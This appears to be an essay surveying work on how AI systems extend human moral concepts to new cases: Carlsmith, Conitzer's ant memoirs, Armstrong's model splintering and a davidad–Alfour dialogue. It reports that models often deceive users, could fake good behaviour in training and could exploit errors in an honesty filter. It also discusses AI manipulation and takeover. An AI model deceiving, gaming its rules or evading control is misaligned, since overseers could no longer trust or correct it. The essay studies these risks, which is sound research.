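A language model trained on everything written before ventilators would have had no answer for these patients, even if it were firmly motivated to act on our concept of death. Similarly, a model trained on the law books of 1850 would have no answer for aeroplanes. The fifth premise of the argument about values, that behaviour extends sensibly to new cases, assumes that a sensible extension exists and that the concept is enough to find it.

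### An extension that is only ours

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats philosophy as the way people handle such cases. A philosopher proposes an analysis, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on unusual examples. When the analysis conflicts with our intuitions, the philosopher revises one or the other until they fit together as well as possible, a state called reflective equilibrium. In machine learning terms, the familiar examples are the training data and the unusual ones are out of distribution.

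Carlsmith doubts that refining and extending human values always has one correct result. People who start with the same values might still disagree about whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, because they extend those values differently. We may still care a great deal which extension an AI uses, because there is one we would endorse on reflection. But we may not understand our own method of extending values well enough to describe it.

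For this reason Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, rather than philosophy that is simply correct. Any intelligent species might arrive at the same mathematics. If ethics isn't like that, teaching it to an AI is more like raising someone in a particular culture. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether they will choose to do it. A model could know how people would extend the concept of "consent" to a new situation and still extend it differently when it acts.

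Training would also have little evidence with which to correct a bad extrapolation of a moral concept, because no event shows that a moral conclusion was mistaken. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people extending a concept when a real case forces them to, and building better ways for people to judge an AI's reasoning. The first commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that people's judgments would stay reliable when a much more capable system was optimising for their approval. The commenter also pointed out that people disagree so much about philosophy that a lot of it must be wrong. Developers would then have to impose one philosophical tradition on everybody or have AIs reproduce all the traditions, and neither option is attractive. Carlsmith regards "whose philosophy?" as the same problem as "aligned to whom?" and leaves it open.

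He also thinks most such mistakes would not be disasters. Someone who values life need not worry much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because the differences from ordinary life that make the case doubtful also remove most of what that person values. This is often true, but the patients on ventilators are an exception. They were a borderline case of death, and few decisions in medicine mattered more than whether to switch off the machine. Carlsmith's stronger point is that killing everyone, or lying to escape human control, is plainly wrong by our standards, and an AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognize that.

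### What the ants could not ask for

People at least understand the options in the pig and ventilator cases. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that we could not have imagined and that our concepts fit badly. No one can give an example, because any option we can describe is one we have thought of. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans who serve them. In each memoir, the ants have tried a different approach to alignment.

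| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease kills colonies, and it doesn't occur to the humans to study it |
| Anything that leads to the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| The same old tasks, with science as a hobby | They identify the fungus responsible and do nothing about it |
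| Give information only | They cannot explain infection to an ant |
| Use their science, but only through actions an ant would recognise | They steer infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their hills unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that don't know what a planet is |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council settles on sending some ants off at close to the speed of light |

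The anteater farms resemble older stories about badly specified goals, but the ants could neither have foreseen the problem nor understood it afterwards. The council's problem is the most basic. Ants that could understand relativity would be very different creatures, so there may be no fact about what these ants would want from it. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on a human idea of what is good for ants, not on the ants' own concepts.

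But in four of the seven memoirs, the ants die of a disease that would presumably have killed them even without humans. Only the anteater farms clearly leave them worse off. Most of the memoirs therefore show that an AI confined to our concepts would miss enormous benefits, which is a much milder conclusion than that it would be dangerous. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for such an AI, provided they acknowledge the limits.

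People also differ from ants in being able to learn. If a superintelligence were only somewhat ahead of a talented person who had studied one subject for a lifetime, we could still take part in its decisions with effort and help. Conitzer thinks such a small lead is unlikely, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are probably not near any limit of intelligence. He finds it more realistic that dangerous systems will be far ahead of us in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, but still behind in others. Today's alignment methods might work for those systems.

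Conitzer thinks that for a true superintelligence, a lot depends on whether moral realism is correct, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, such a system would be more likely than we are to discover them, but we might not like what it found. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

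### Noticing that a concept has run out

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed using language models to supply normative assumptions, has a general explanation for what happened to "death". People state goals such as "save lives" using the features of a model of the world, not atoms. When the world changes, or someone adopts a better model of it, the old features may stop fitting, which Armstrong calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the skill of carrying a goal over to the new features, and it is called value generalisation when the concepts are ones people care about.

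Extrapolating from human concepts is harder for values than for facts, because observations correct only factual mistakes. A powerful enough AI might predict the world atom by atom without needing the concept "human", but we would not want it to drop that concept from its goals.

In a series of posts in 2026, Armstrong argued that people use "strong generalisation", a largely unconscious mixture of abilities, to pursue an aim in a new situation without losing track of what is going on. He divides it roughly into three steps: noticing that something about the situation doesn't fit, picking out the features that matter, and weighing them to reach a verdict. Ordinary image classifiers fail at the first step. One that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf photographs would keep using the background, with no sign that anything was wrong, until someone retrained it.

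Language models are good at the third step, since they can discuss at length how different moral views apply to a case. Armstrong thinks they are weak at the first two because they accept the description they receive. A description of slavery can make it sound ideal by leaving out what is central and dwelling on minor details.

Armstrong tried this on a version of Claude Fable by adapting an old story. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude recognised the resemblance to the old story and even recommended that the man use a chicken, but didn't consider that he might already be holding one. The test shows little by itself, since the wording is misleading and would fool plenty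 of people too. But Anthropic's models made a similar mistake in the hacking exercises, when they kept trusting a description of their surroundings that the evidence contradicted.

Armstrong's readers disagreed about the cause. One argued that anybody at the scene would have seen the chicken, while the model received only a few words, and that the phrase "a featherless biped" contains about 83 bits of information. On this view, the model failed for lack of visual information rather than ability. Armstrong agreed that adding a system trained to describe scenes would solve this problem, but he expects the combination to fail somewhere else. He admitted that optimists can point to developers' record of fixing failures, while sceptics can point to the same record because each fix is followed by a new failure.

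Another reader thought that people exaggerate how much worse than humans these models are at generalising. That seems right about abilities, and Armstrong understates recent progress when he says AI is roughly where it was in 2022. But the reader added that generalising abilities well does not guarantee generalising values well, and Armstrong agreed. He also expects that a method for generalising values would make systems more capable in other ways, so he would rather give it to weak systems now than to strong ones later.

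Armstrong hasn't published the details of his method. He says developers could test whether a system generalises human values at least as well as any person would. That would be a good test for cases people agree about. In the case of the patient on the ventilator, people had no agreed answer to compare with the system's.

### Has any model grasped what good is?

Extending moral concepts would be much easier if goodness were a natural abstraction, one that any capable enough learner would discover. In a *Dialogue* from January 2026, the AI safety researcher known as davidad defended the view that it is, against Gabriel Alfour, who wants the world to slow down AI development.

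davidad thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. His explanation is that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them into more coherent ones. He doesn't claim that the models reliably act on this understanding. They still often try to deceive their users, he says, and he blames the way developers use rewards to train them for coding, along with hostile instructions. He compares them to a student who has understood differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam.

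Alfour thinks no human or model has found a concept of good that extrapolates reliably. He argues that human morality works in narrow areas close to everyday experience and fails badly outside them. He says models have learned our confused understanding of good, which is easier to learn than good itself, and that they give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. He recommends changing only one or two things about the world at a time and checking the results before going further.

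Alfour and davidad soon came to abortion, a case much like the ventilator. davidad said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and extremely serious weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objected that most babies could not survive without their parents either. He also doubted that a machine able to keep a three-month fetus alive would change the moral question much, whereas davidad thought it would. Even if goodness is a natural abstraction, two people who have thought hard about it still disagree about this case.

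Alfour said he would be persuaded that morality is like calculus if it had a standard definition and whole classes of moral problems had agreed solutions. davidad replied that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that rights to life and property may be early results of the same kind. Alfour thinks those rights have so many qualifications that they show how little we understand. davidad predicts that most of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032.

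davidad's evidence about current models comes largely from talking to them. He believes that question-and-answer tests do not capture a model's grasp of goodness, but that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour answered that spending that long on anything changes a person's associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion counts. davidad partly accepted this, saying that he would have stayed away from language models if he had been protecting his own judgment. His impressions may be right, but they give other people little reason to agree with him. He also cited emergent misalignment, which is a sign that models can generalise moral concepts broadly, but those experiments also showed that a model may generalise from its training examples to a concept nobody intended.

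Two suggestions in the discussion below the dialogue would provide better evidence. Alfour suggested objecting when a model tells a few lies and seeing what it does next. If it stopped lying altogether, instead of moving on to subtler lies, that would suggest it had a general concept of lying. davidad said he still encountered subtle deceptions every day. A reader proposed looking at moral and political questions that models answer differently in different languages. The reader said that earlier versions of DeepSeek, when asked in Russian, sometimes gave Russia's position on the war in Ukraine and moralised more about drug use. A model that had found a natural concept of good should give the same answers to such questions in every language.

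### When a better concept replaces ours

davidad expects more capable systems to correct our concepts, and thinks this makes alignment easier. The same process could carry a system away from us. Wentworth has named this as the main difference between his view and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to think in concepts quite alien to ours, while Wentworth expects it to keep the natural ones.

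Conitzer mentions an example used by other researchers, in which people may care about what happens to ghosts and an AI works out that there are no ghosts. The AI could drop the concern, or it could decide that people really cared about the memory of the dead. A reader of the dialogue raised the harder case of the Aztecs, who believed that human sacrifice sustained the gods. Correcting that belief might show that the Aztecs' values were much like ours, or that they valued sacrifice for other reasons as well.

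Carlsmith worries about the same thing happening to the rules that keep an AI safe. If an AI's concept of lying depends on one way of understanding the world, the rule against lying may stop constraining the AI when it moves to a better one. An AI committed to honesty might also conclude, on reflection, that honesty is misguided or that something else outweighs it. People revise their values in this way too, as when someone who once thought it was fine to eat meat decides that it is wrong. So when an AI departs from our use of a concept, we can't tell from that alone whether it has improved on the concept or drifted away from it.

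### Small errors under hard optimisation

Greater ability also lets a system search through more options, and this can turn a small error in a concept into a large one. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI's concept of a good outcome is right about 999 options in every 1,000 and wildly overrates the other one. If the AI considers n options and takes the one it rates highest, it will take an overrated one whenever there is one to find. The chance of that is

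1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Options considered | Chance of choosing an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The concept is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. This is one way to understand value fragility, the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the claim. Nobody he knows of has worked it out rigorously. The usual reasoning would apply equally to two people whose values differ slightly, or to one person at different ages, which many would find hard to believe. The reasoning doesn't apply to values that are mainly about preventing something, such as suffering, or that include some concern for how things go by other people's standards. Yudkowsky himself now puts less emphasis on near misses, because he expects current methods to miss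 by much more.

His main reply is still that developers should build AIs that follow instructions rather than a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to pursue its own values forever without correction. He points out that, by the usual arguments, even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world, because it could do more good that way.

An AI that follows instructions can use a concept such as honesty as a filter. It discards the actions that seem dishonest and chooses among the rest on other grounds, without looking for the most honest action possible. Suppose one in 1,000 actions that pass the filter is dishonest. If the AI's other grounds are unrelated to the filter's mistakes, it will act dishonestly about once in 1,000 choices, however many actions it considers. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that recognising a cat in an unusual photograph requires a less exact concept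 than creating the most catlike image possible.

An AI's concept of honesty might differ slightly from the human one. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will deceive us in a real one. The difference matters only if honesty and schmonesty disagree in situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith has seen no argument that small errors in an AI's criteria for rejecting power usually lead to catastrophe, comparable to the argument about small errors in its long-term values. That is a fair challenge to pessimists, but the criteria could still be fragile even if no one has shown that they are.

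He admits that his reply leaves several problems unsolved. One is the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Suppose the AI is told to make money, and the dishonest actions that slip through the filter are more profitable than any honest one. Choosing the most profitable action then favours the filter's mistakes, so the chance of a dishonest choice among 1,000 actions goes back up to 63%. The AI ends up exploiting errors in its concept of honesty by seeking profit, even though it was never trying to maximise honesty or to be dishonest.

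Another problem is how much weight the AI should give the rule. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the rule for a large enough gain. If the rule is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with tiny risks of breaking it and be useless for anything else. Carlsmith prefers a finite weight, which developers would have to set so as to avoid both failures. His reply also does not rule out an AI that fakes good behaviour in training, and he accepts that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

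One commenter thought these concessions went too far, because "corrigibility" originally described a system that would not look for ways around its own restrictions. The commenter also argued that people follow moral rules partly because they care what sort of person they are, whereas an AI trained for results may learn the rules only superficially. If post-training works by selecting a character, as the persona theory holds, that character might give the AI something like a person's self-image.

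Carlsmith relies partly on limits to what AI systems can do. A concept only has to withstand as much optimisation as a particular AI applies to it, and developers can also restrict the AI's options. He hopes these limits will make AIs of intermediate ability safe enough to help researchers with the harder questions, including how to make later systems extend concepts as we would.

He thinks manipulation is the main case that cannot wait. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. A highly capable AI would know how a person would react to each wording, far better than a parent knows how a child would, so it would constantly face new versions of the question. It could not always ask people, because there might be no time or the situation might be too complicated for anyone to follow. And if a person would say yes to one wording and no to another,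 the AI would have to decide which wording was fair before it could ask. Researchers could leave questions such as how to govern space until they had better AIs to help, but those AIs would already be in a position to manipulate them.
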